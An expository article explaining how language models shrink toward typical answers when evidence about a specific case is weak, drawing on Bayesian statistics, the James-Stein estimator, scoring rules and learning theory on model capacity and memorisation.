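# Shrinkage toward the prior as a source of systematic factual error in language models

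## What shrinkage toward the prior means and what errors it predicts

Shrinkage toward the prior is a source of factual error in language models. A model with little information about a particular person, place or event tends to give the answer that is usual for cases of that kind. For example, suppose a minor painter named Erik Lindqvist was born in Duluth, Minnesota, and a model asked for his country of birth answers "Sweden". The answer is wrong, but it is a sensible guess because most people with such names were born in Sweden.

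If Lindqvist had come from Gothenburg, the same guess would have been correct and would have looked like knowledge. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* with the children's author Astrid Lindgren. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. Recent models make errors that resemble the Lindqvist case. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) checked what 20 models stated about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. The errors included calling the Belgian Marie-Françoise Plissart French and the American Whitmell P. Martin British. Their names could explain both errors, though Giordano and Razniewski did not test this.

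### From next-word training to a prior

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over an enormous body of text. The trained model approximates the probability of any continuation given the words before it, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rather than storing a table of replies.

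Log loss pushes these probabilities toward real frequencies. Suppose the training text mentions the birthplaces of 100 people with Swedish-sounding names, the model cannot tell them apart, and 90 of them were born in Sweden. The average penalty is then lowest when the model gives "Sweden" exactly 90%. Raising that figure would add more penalty on the ten exceptions than it removed on the other ninety, and lowering it would add more on the ninety than it removed on the ten. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. If a model's more probable outputs were collectively too probable or not probable enough, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor and rescaling would lower the loss, so training could still easily improve the model. Pretraining therefore tends to produce calibrated models, whose answers given 70% probability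 are right about 70% of the time.

The 90% for Sweden is part of the model's prior, the probabilities it gives to possible answers based on the kind of question, before it uses any details of the case. Suppose the prior also gives 6% to the United States and 4% to all other countries combined. The typical answer is the one with the highest prior probability, here "Sweden". Lindqvist of Duluth is an exception, a case whose true answer differs from the typical one.

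Evidence is whatever information the model has about Lindqvist in particular, either in its weights or in the user's question. Suppose training left a faint trace of one newspaper notice about the painter, and such a trace is five times as likely for a person born in the United States as for anyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the 6% for the United States by five and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The result is the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence: about 73% for Sweden and 24% for the United States. The evidence substantially raised the probability of the correct answer, but "Sweden" is still the most probable. If the trace had been a hundred times as likely instead of five, the United States would have reached 86% and become the most probable answer.

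The prior depends on which group the question places the case in. A Swedish-sounding name places Lindqvist among people with such names. The words "was born in" alone define a much wider group, and Saynova and colleagues mention London as a completion that this wording can prompt regardless of the name before it.

### Why shrink at all?

In statistics, shrinkage means moving an estimate for one case toward the typical value for its group. The weaker the evidence about the case, the further the estimate moves. This is easiest to see with quantities. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models tasks that psychologists have long given to people, such as judging the ratio between the lengths of two lines. In one experiment, Llama-4 Maverick's answers bunched toward the middle of the range, with low values judged too high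 and high values too low. People show the same bias. A weighted average of the observed value and a prior expectation reproduces the pattern, with noisier observations given less weight.

Such averaging is a reasonable response to noise. An extreme reading is more likely than a middling one to be exaggerated by noise, so pulling it toward the middle reduces the average error, though it misjudges lines that really are extreme. Averaging would barely improve the estimates of models that read the lines accurately, and those models showed little of the bias.

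When a fact has no intermediate values, as with a person's country, shrinkage moves probability toward the typical answer. The user sees either the right answer or the typical one, since no answer lies halfway between Sweden and the United States. If a model has no information to distinguish the 100 people in the example, answering "Sweden" every time gets 90 of them right, and no other policy does better. In all ten errors, the model answers "Sweden" when the right answer is another country.

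### The errors to expect

If models shrink toward the prior, their wrong answers should lean toward the typical one. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the subject, named someone or somewhere better known than the correct answer. The low end of that range is weak evidence, because guesses with no lean would often name someone or somewhere better known too. The birthplace errors are stronger evidence because they were concentrated in a few well-known cities. The number of different cities named was only 13% of the number of wrong answers, while the equivalent figure for names in the film and song questions was about 80%. Some of that gap is to be expected, since many players share a home town.

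*NameBERT* (2026) took 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names and compared the origins of the names GPT-4o wrongly gave with those of the correct names. The two distributions largely matched, so the model was not replacing Japanese names with English ones wholesale, as a cruder version of the prediction would imply. The result is consistent with the narrower claim that the model is pulled toward the typical Japanese name. A question about a Japanese prize already suggests a Japanese winner, and such a pull would not change the distribution of origins.

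Errors should also recur. If a model's posterior has a clear peak at the wrong answer, the model will mostly repeat that answer when asked again, and other models trained on similar text should have similar peaks. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 random samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly and identified the errors that appeared in every sample. These errors stayed about as frequent, or became slightly more frequent, as models grew larger, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models. In *Do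 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, the larger Llama 3.1-70B also made the same error every time on only 9.6%. This low overlap is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a larger model will get many of the smaller one's questions right. But the 9.6% does suggest that many repeated errors are specific to one model and don't come from a prior that all models share.

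The most distinctive prediction is that errors should cluster on exceptions. Suppose two equally obscure painters are named Lindqvist, one from Gothenburg and one from Duluth. Plain ignorance would produce mistakes about their nationalities at similar rates, whereas shrinkage would get the Swede right and the American wrong. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), a model given only names took Francis Zé, a Cameroonian, for French. Fame can cause similar errors in multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. Fame is only a proxy for typicality, however, since the best-known option need not be the usual answer to that kind of question.

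Finally, the pull toward the prior should weaken as evidence about the case grows. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, observed this for the broadest prior a model has, the overall frequency of each token in text. They split a model's prediction into that frequency, raised to a power, and a factor that depends on the context. A power of one gives frequency its full weight, and a power of zero removes it. Over 200 Wikipedia passages, the power began high and fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when they shuffled the words and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. Because this prior is over words rather than facts about people, the result is an analogy for the Lindqvist case, not a direct test of it. For facts, shrinkage and ordinary ignorance both predict fewer errors about better-known subjects. Shrinkage also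 predicts that, as evidence thins out, the wrong answers will be closer to what is typical of similar cases.

### Other sources of wrong answers

Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. In that example, the text about the specific case is wrong, whereas a model can call Lindqvist Swedish even if no text ever has. The two kinds of error are harder to distinguish when people also guess from the typical case. If a careless biographer assumed that Lindqvist was Swedish and put it in print, a model that repeated the claim would be copying the biographer's guess.

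Some questions have no typical answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. With 365 nearly equal candidates, the prior is almost flat, so wrong answers scatter instead of recurring. Priors range from flat to peaked, and researchers have to choose where to divide them. Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as a guess if it ranked among a model's top three for only one wording of the question. That rule classed "France" as a guess for the origin of Jean Trembley, who came from Geneva, even though a French name would suggest that answer.

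Outdated facts are another source of error. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, as Lin notes, so a model trained on text from before September 2022 will name Elizabeth II as the British monarch. That answer was correct when the text appeared, and the error does not come from a lack of evidence about the case. The same error is harder to classify in a model trained a year later, whose training data includes reports of Charles III's accession but far more text in which Elizabeth reigns. If that model still answers "Elizabeth II", a frequent association has outweighed a rarer true one, much as in shrinkage.

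A model can reason incorrectly even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task, because DeepSeek-V3 processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letter by letter. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out. Other errors have less clear causes. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a model may answer "lead", which is a failure to reason about the word "pound" but also the usual answer to a question about lead and feathers. Liu and colleagues traced a similar mix of causes in a small Llama model that had to divide cookies at a party. After "There are 4 friends", the model produced a comma, a very frequent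 token, and then left the host out of the count. The word "invited", which leads to the right count, already had a probability of 16%. When the researchers reduced the weight of token frequency, "invited" became the most likely next word and the model calculated the correct answer.

### Shrinkage as an interpretation

"Shrinkage" is an interpretation of how models behave, and most of the relevant studies use other terms, such as popularity bias, heuristics, overconfidence or correlated errors. A model whose answers are pulled toward the usual value may be weighing a prior against evidence, but a fixed drift toward some anchor would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two, Ma and colleagues tested whether models relied more on the prior when images were blurred or the history of earlier trials was longer, as a Bayesian reasoner should.

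Lin instead objects to the popular slogan that language models "regress to the mean", because it confuses the probabilities a model has learned with the outputs that one way of choosing among them produces. In the Lindqvist case, a model that gives Sweden a probability of 73% will say "Sweden" about three times in four if it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most probable answer. Some of the error may therefore come from how the answer is chosen rather than from what the model has learned.

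The evidence comes from statistical and learning theory, training experiments with controlled facts, counts of observed errors, tests in which the typical answer is wrong, studies of model internals, comparisons of decoding methods and preference tuning, and tests of remedies.

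## Statistical theory: when the most accurate rule gets the exceptions wrong

Shrinkage has an exact formula when both the true values and the noise follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose the true values in a group vary around the group mean with a standard deviation of τ, and each observation adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is then

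estimate = B × group mean + (1 − B) × observation, where B = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

B is the weight given to the group mean. It is close to 1 when noise is much larger than the real differences between cases, and close to 0 when observations are precise. If the group mean is 100 and σ and τ are both 10, B is 0.5 and an observation of 140 gives an estimate of 120. If σ were 30, B would be 0.9 and the same observation would give an estimate of 104.

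Reporting the raw observation gives an average squared error of 100, the variance of the noise, and shrinkage cuts this to 50. The result is different for a case whose true value is 140. Its observations average 140, but its shrunken estimates average 120, and this 20-point bias adds 400 to the expected squared error. The noise, which the formula halves, adds another 25, for a total of 425, compared with 100 for the raw observation. Shrinkage lowers the expected error for cases whose true value lies within 17.3 points of the mean and raises it for those further out, about one case in twelve.

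In another sense, the estimate of 120 is unbiased. Among all cases with an observation of 140, the true values average 120, because most of these cases are less extreme ones that noise pushed upward. The bias appears only when someone sorts the cases by true value, as researchers do when they check a model's answers against a reference work and look at the exceptions separately.

### From Stein's proof to a batting average

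The formula depends on a prior, since someone has to supply the group mean and τ. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved a result that needs no prior. The usual way to estimate several unknown quantities from one equally noisy observation of each was to report the observations themselves. Stein showed that for three or more quantities, another rule has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. No such rule exists for one or two. Intuitively, noise tends to scatter a set of observations more widely than the true values, so pulling them all in a little brings the set as a whole closer to the truth.

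In 1961 James and Stein published an explicit rule of this kind in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*. For p quantities and a noise variance of 1, it multiplies every observation by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared observations. This moves the estimates toward zero, but the statistician could choose any other point in advance. The fraction (p − 2)/S replaces B and is calculated from the data, so the shrinkage is slight when the observations are widely scattered and S is large. If all the true values are zero, the expected total error is 2, compared with p for the raw observations. The advantage decreases as the true values move away from zero, but it never disappears.

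The guarantee covers only the total squared error. Stein remarked in 1956 that the overall gain must make the estimates of some quantities worse, and he calculated how much worse they could get. Suppose 99 of 100 true values are zero, the last is 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying every measurement by about one half, the best common shrinkage factor, reduces the expected total squared error from 100 to about 50. About half of what remains falls on the one unusual value, whose expected squared error rises from 1 to about 25. Stein wrote that such an "extreme concentration of the error in one component" might be intolerable for some purposes. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a book chapter by the statistician Bradley Efron, includes a simulation with a milder version of this problem. Nine of its ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth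 was 4. The James–Stein rule improved the estimates of all nine and nearly doubled the squared error of the tenth.

In the best-known illustration, from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975), Efron and Morris took 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of it. The estimated shrinkage factor B was 0.79, so each player's own record received about a fifth of the weight. On a scale that made the noise roughly equal across players, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. Predictions became more accurate for 15 players and less accurate for three.

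One of the three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included as an unusually good hitter. Clemente started the season at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of it, while the shrunken prediction was .290. Shrinkage made the estimate only slightly worse, since the raw average was too high by .054 and the shrunken one too low by .056, but later writers made Clemente the standard example of how shrinkage harms exceptions. Shrinkage can also help an exceptional case when the evidence about it happens to be misleading. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then hit .316, the second-best figure in the group. The prediction of .244 was far too low, but much better than Munson's own early record.

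All 18 players had batted equally often, so the same B applied to each. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes varied widely. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above expectation, had very noisy data, so its B was 0.88 and its estimate fell to 3.5% above expectation. The second-highest city, at 21%, had precise data and a B of 0.10, so its estimate fell only to 19%. A language model's evidence is similarly uneven. It may have thousands of documents about one painter and a single notice about another. If the model shrinks as the formula prescribes, and the two painters are equally unusual, it will pull its estimate for the second much further toward the prior.

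### Protecting the unusual case

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy in their 1971 paper *Limiting the Risk of Bayes and Empirical Bayes Estimators*. Their "limited translation" rules shrink as usual but never move an estimate more than a fixed distance from the observation. Estimates for typical cases are almost the same as under ordinary shrinkage, while extreme observations keep most of their distance from the group.

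In the example with a mean of 100, a cap of 10 points turns an observation of 140 into an estimate of 130 instead of 120. The following table gives the expected squared error of four rules, over the whole group and for two true values.

| Rule | Whole group | True value 100 | True value 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the observation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Report the group mean | 100 | 0 | 1,600 |
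| Shrink by half | 50 | 25 | 425 |
| Shrink by half, moving at most 10 points | 53 | 28 | 197 |

The cap more than halves the error for the exception and gives up only about 6% of what shrinkage saved overall.

For the baseball players, Efron and Morris calculated that one version of the cap would reduce the largest expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, while keeping 80% of the overall improvement from shrinkage. This cap predicted .351 for Clemente, who actually hit .346. A slightly looser cap had a lower total error on these players than full shrinkage did. But the tighter cap also lowered Munson's prediction from .244 to .218, further from the truth. Such a rule uses only the observations, so it protects players with extreme records, who do not always have extreme ability.

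A cap also guards against a wrong prior. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, write that rules with good average performance "may also fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". They return to a 1952 proposal by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann to minimise the average error under a prior while keeping the expected error below a ceiling for every possible true value. This is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the prior describes most cases but a small share could come from anywhere. In one of Koenker and Gu's examples, the prior allows only two true values, −2 and 2. The ordinary Bayes rule's error then has no limit, because the true value could be arbitrarily far from both. When the rule allows for 20% of cases to come from elsewhere, its worst expected error is about 1.67 times the noise variance.

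### When the answer has to be one thing or the other

Limited translation works because an estimate can lie between the observed value and the prior mean, but an answer about someone's country of birth has no such middle ground, so exceptions fare worse. Suppose that 95% of novelists who write in Swedish were born in Sweden and the other 5% in Finland, which makes the prior odds 19 to 1 in favour of Sweden. Evidence that is ten times as likely for a novelist born in Finland reduces the odds to 19 to 10, so Sweden is still the better guess. The best single answer changes only when the evidence favours Finland by more than 19 to 1.

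If a model has no evidence about individual novelists and always answers "Sweden", it will be right about 95% of them but wrong about all those born in Finland. It could instead choose randomly according to its probabilities, answering "Sweden" 95% of the time and "Finland" 5% of the time. It would then be right about 5% of the Finnish-born novelists, but its overall accuracy would fall to 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). Out of 1,000 novelists, it would gain two or three correct answers about the Finnish-born and lose 47 or 48 about the Swedish-born. With more than two possible countries, choosing randomly would usually do even worse on the exceptions, because the remaining 5% would be spread among several answers.

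Fairly reliable evidence can have no effect on the answer. Suppose a model's training left it with a clue to each novelist's country of birth, and the clue is right 90% of the time for both Finnish-born and Swedish-born novelists. Following the clue would make the model right 90% of the time, which is below the 95% it gets by always answering "Sweden". When the clue points to Finland, the probability of Finland rises from 5% to 32%, so "Sweden" is still the more likely answer. The most accurate rule is therefore to answer "Sweden" every time, which gets every Finnish-born novelist wrong. If the clue were right 96% of the time, the most accurate rule would be to follow it, and accuracy on the Finnish-born novelists would jump from 0% to 96%. A small improvement in what a model knows can thus cause an abrupt improvement on exceptions.

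### Two ways of scoring the same knowledge

The clue lowers log loss substantially even though it never changes the model's best guess. Without the clue, a model that gives Finland a probability of 5% every time has an average log loss of 0.20. With it, the model can give Finland 32% when the clue points there and 0.6% when it does not, and the average falls to 0.12. Training on log loss would therefore push the model to learn the clue and use it. Accuracy stays at 95% because the best guess is "Sweden" in every case, so scoring only that guess as right or wrong would show no improvement.

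Statisticians describe this difference with the term "proper scoring rule". A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report would give them a worse one (Gneiting and Raftery, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005). Log loss is strictly proper. The forecasting site Metaculus evaluates predictions with the same logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Right-or-wrong scoring is proper but not strictly proper, as Brehmer and Gneiting point out. For a question with two possible answers, the score depends only on which side of one half the probability falls.

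In the novelist example without the clue, a model could give Finland a probability of 49%, 5% or 0.1% and be 95% accurate each time. Its average log loss would be 0.68 at 49%, 0.20 at 5% and 0.35 at 0.1%. A model that gave Finland a probability of zero would also be 95% accurate, but its log loss would be infinite if the data included even one Finnish-born novelist.

A model can therefore assign excellent probabilities and still always be wrong about exceptions. Log loss does not remove shrinkage from those probabilities, since a model with weak evidence should still rate Sweden as more likely. But it does keep the minority answer at its proper probability, so better evidence, a different rule for choosing an answer, or a user who asks for alternatives could bring it out. Giving only the single best guess discards that probability. Decoding and preference-tuning methods that sharpen a model's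 probabilities partly have the same effect.

### Smoothing in word-count models

Earlier language models had an explicit formula for shrinkage. They estimated the probability of a word or character by counting how often it appeared in a sample of text. Raw counts give a probability of zero to anything absent from the sample, and if it later appears, the log loss is infinite. Programmers therefore "smoothed" the counts. The oldest method, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one to the count of every possible word or character before calculating the proportions.

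Suppose a file can contain 256 different characters, and the letter "e" makes up 10 of the first 100. Its raw frequency is 10%, but Laplace's method, which adds one to each count, gives 11/356, or 3.1%. This is equivalent to the formula at the start of the section, with a group value of 1/256, the probability of each character if all were equally common, and B equal to 256/(100 + 256), or 0.72. After 10,000 characters, B falls to 0.025, and if "e" still makes up 10% of the file, its smoothed probability is 9.8%. Adding less than one to each count weakens the shrinkage. Many word-count models also shrank toward something more informative than equal probabilities. If a phrase such as "Lindqvist was born in" was rare or missing in the sample, they gave more weight to the words that followed the shorter and much more common "was born in".

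In 2001 Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed how much the choice of group matters. They used several smoothing methods to predict computer files one character at a time, and measured how many bytes each method needed to encode a file beyond the minimum set by the file's own character frequencies. This is log loss in different units. On an English-language paper of about 53,000 characters, Laplace's method needed 236 extra bytes, adding one half to each count needed 156, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own method needed 71. Their method allowed for two possible groups, files that use all 256 characters and files of formatted English that use only 107, and it quickly identified the paper as English.

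The same method did badly on one of the books. That file contained two characters missing from the list of 107, and the method gave such characters a probability of zero under the English hypothesis. Their appearance ruled out that hypothesis, so the method treated the book as a file that might contain anything. It needed 219 extra bytes, compared with 105 for the best rival. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then gave characters outside the list a small probability. The narrow group had improved predictions for ordinary text, but it was safe to use only with this allowance for exceptions.

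The code of modern language models does not calculate B. Learning theory is needed to determine whether training produces a similar pull toward the prior, and which exceptions a model will store when its capacity is limited.

### When errors on exceptions cost more

So far every wrong answer about a novelist has counted equally. Suppose instead that calling a Finnish-born novelist Swedish is three times as bad as the opposite mistake. "Finland" then becomes the better answer once the evidence favours it by more than 19/3, or about 6.3 to 1. The clue that is right 90% of the time favours Finland by 9 to 1, so a model should now follow it. Out of 1,000 novelists, always answering "Sweden" produces 50 errors with a penalty of 3 each, or 150 in total. Following the clue produces 95 errors about the Swedish-born, with a penalty of 1 each, and 5 about the Finnish-born, for a total penalty of 110.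 Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, but accuracy on the exceptions rises from zero to 90%. If calling a Finnish-born novelist Swedish were more than 19 times as bad as the opposite mistake, a model with no evidence should answer "Finland" every time.

Tripling the penalty for one mistake has the same effect on the choice of answer as tripling the prior odds of Finland. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, use the corresponding result for quantities to tackle what they call the "Clemente problem". The usual formula shrinks every player's estimate by the same proportion, however exceptional the player. A larger τ would not solve this, because it would also weaken the shrinkage for ordinary players. Pericchi and Perez instead penalise errors more heavily for players far from the group mean, and show that this is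 equivalent to using a prior with heavier tails, in which extreme ability is less rare than in a normal distribution.

One such prior, the double exponential, behaves much like limited translation. Another, the Cauchy, gives the group less influence the further an observation is from it. Pericchi and Perez's predictions for Clemente rose from .290 with a normal prior to .304 with the double exponential and .314 with the Cauchy, still below his actual .346. Both alternatives shrank players near the middle slightly more than the normal prior did, so Clemente's higher predictions did not come from weaker shrinkage for everyone.

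The equivalence makes it hard to infer a model's beliefs from its answers. A model that says "Finland" unusually often may misjudge how common Finnish-born novelists are, or its training may have penalised one mistake more than the other. Its probabilities could distinguish the two explanations, if they are still calibrated.

### Is an optimal guess an error?

An answer is an error if it is false, so a wrong "Sweden" is an error even when no better guess was available. Whether the rule behind the answer is at fault is a separate question, and depends on whether another rule could have done better with the same information. Pericchi and Perez similarly argue that the poor prediction for Clemente follows logically from the assumptions, and that anyone who finds it unacceptable has to change the assumptions.

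Always answering "Sweden" is the best rule if the model has no useful evidence, all mistakes are equally bad and 95% of the novelists that people ask about are from Sweden. The last condition can fail even when the model has learned the frequencies in its training text perfectly. If readers in Helsinki ask most of the questions and 30% of the novelists they ask about are Finnish-born, the rule's accuracy falls to 70%. A model with the 90% clue should then follow it, because the prior odds are only 7 to 3. The rule is also a bad one if the model has evidence that favours Finland by 40 to 1. Someone who sees only the wrong answer can't tell whether the model failed to use such evidence or made an unlucky guess.

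A model can be calibrated and still get every exception wrong. If 95% of the novelists in a group were born in Sweden and the rest in Finland, a model that answers "Sweden" with 95% confidence for all of them is calibrated, but it is wrong about every novelist born in Finland. Instructing it to say "I don't know" when its confidence is below 90% would change nothing, because its confidence is always 95%.

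Even the most accurate rule for individual cases can mislead people who combine its answers to describe a group. Efron and Morris's shrunken predictions ran from .239 to .290, while the players' actual averages ran from .200 to .346. Anyone who used the predictions to describe the league would have concluded that its players were much more alike than they were. When the answers are categories, some can disappear entirely. If 50 of 1,000 novelists were born in Finland, a list of the most accurate guesses would label no one Finnish-born. Drawing each birthplace at random in proportion to its frequency would label about 50 novelists Finnish-born, but only two or three of those labels would be correct.

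## Learning theory: which exceptions a model will store

A model can say someone was born in Sweden even though its training text correctly gave another birthplace. Storing a fact takes up some of the model's limited capacity, and training tends to store it only if doing so lowers the log loss more than other uses of the same capacity would.

Suppose the chemist Karin Lindqvist was born in Norway, but a model that has learned only the usual pattern for such names gives Sweden a probability of 90% and Norway 2%. Each time the training text gives her birthplace as Norway, the model's loss is 5.6 bits (−log₂ 0.02). Suppose also that storing the fact takes 30 bits of capacity and reduces this loss to almost zero. If the text mentions her birthplace five times, storing the fact saves 28 bits, which is less than the 30 bits it takes. Six mentions would save 34 bits, enough to justify storing it.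 The model could therefore be trained on the fact five times and still answer "Sweden".

The number of bits assumed for storing an exception is only illustrative, but it is reasonable. Singling out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, and naming one of 200 countries takes up to 7.6 more.

For a Lindqvist who was born in Sweden, the penalty for not storing the birthplace is only 0.15 bits per mention, so storing it would not save bits overall until the 198th mention. Storing an exception saves far more bits per mention, but errors still fall on exceptions because the prior gives the right answer only in the typical case, where the model doesn't need to store anything.

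*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats training as data compression, a search for a short two-part description of the text. The first part is the model. The second is the extra information needed to reconstruct the text from the model's predictions, and its length is the log loss in bits. In this account, the model stores grammar first, then common facts, then rarer ones, and the same order appears in training runs. Whatever exceeds the model's capacity stays in the second part.

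Gradient training, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, does not explicitly do this accounting for each fact, and a fact can be partly stored. Like the clue to the novelists' birthplaces, a partial trace can lower the loss without changing the answer. Raising the probability of Norway from 2% to 32% would save 4 of the 5.6 bits per mention, but Sweden would still be the most probable answer at about 62%.

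### Capacity as a knapsack

A model's file is the same size whatever its weights encode, so leaving out a fact helps only if the model can use the capacity for something else. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare an ideal learner to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most per unit of space. The value of a bit of capacity is how much it reduces the expected loss.

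For a collection of unrelated facts that all appear with frequency p, they prove that the lowest achievable loss is

loss = C + p × max(H − M, 0),

where M is the capacity in bits, H is the total information in the facts, and C is the loss that remains once the model has stored them all. Each bit spent on these facts is worth p until none are left to store. Ordinary web text behaves differently, because the first bits capture very common patterns and later ones capture rarer patterns. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size, with exponent α, the value of another bit falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). An ideal learner spends its capacity on web text until that value drops to p, and only then starts on the facts. The frequency a fact needs is therefore also proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

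Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter or less of the mixture, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training helped little. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

That seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which storing a fact saves more bits than it uses by the sixth mention. But the calculation fixed the threshold for storing a fact at 30 bits, whereas in a longer training run, using the same capacity for web text also saves more bits. Whether the model stores a fact therefore depends on how frequent the fact is relative to everything else competing for the capacity. The model also couldn't fall back on typical answers, because Gu and colleagues drew each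 person's details at random. If the names had hinted at the birthplaces, a model that stored no individual birthplaces would still have got the typical ones right.

The theory also predicts that discarding some facts can help a model learn more facts overall, because each remaining fact then appears more often. In one experiment, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. Keeping only about 56% of them raised accuracy on the full set to 40%, but when 62.5% were kept, each biography was still too rare and accuracy stayed near zero.

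In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the threshold fell about 14-fold when model size increased tenfold, compared with a predicted 19-fold drop. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend for real facts in three families of open models from 2023 and 2024. Larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects, although the rate of improvement varied between families. Real facts differ in how hard they are to learn, so a collection of them may show no sharp transition even if each fact has its own threshold.

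### How much room is there?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented people whose birthplaces, employers and other details were random, then calculated the minimum information a model would need to reproduce the details as accurately as it did. Models stored about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about one bit after seeing it 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

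Later measurements differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that models trained on random strings memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. The transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) held about 0.8 bits per parameter when trained on random labels. The figure evidently depends on the architecture, the data and the training.

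These are also estimates of total capacity, and only part of that capacity stores facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li used seven times as much "junk" text as useful text, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures per fact. At 1,000 exposures it fell only 1.3-fold, so the junk text mainly reduced storage of rarer facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, suggest that language and reasoning skills take up capacity first because they lower the training loss more, and that training methods which discourage memorisation further reduce the share left for facts.

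Even the higher estimates of capacity are small compared with the volume of training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. Much of that text is repetitive, but the facts alone may still exceed a smaller model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

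### If storage were free

With enough capacity, a model could store facts that appear only once in its training data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that storing such cases can be necessary for high accuracy, even though many of them will never be useful. The argument concerns classification, such as naming the object in a picture, when the data include many rare kinds of case (a "long tail").

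Suppose a training set of n examples contains a single picture of an unusual bird. The picture may be an outlier that will never recur, and then memorising its label gains nothing. Or it may come from a rare kind that makes up about 1/n of all pictures, and then memorising the label will help with future examples. One picture is not enough to determine which case applies. In a long-tailed distribution, many kinds have a frequency of around 1/n, so a learner that does not memorise single examples loses a lot of accuracy in total.

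Feldman proved that when a learner fails to fit examples that are the only ones of their kind, the extra error is at least the number of those examples multiplied by the expected frequency of their kinds. He applied this bound to 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them added about 7 percentage points to the error. The lowest possible error was about 15% with ten equally common labels.

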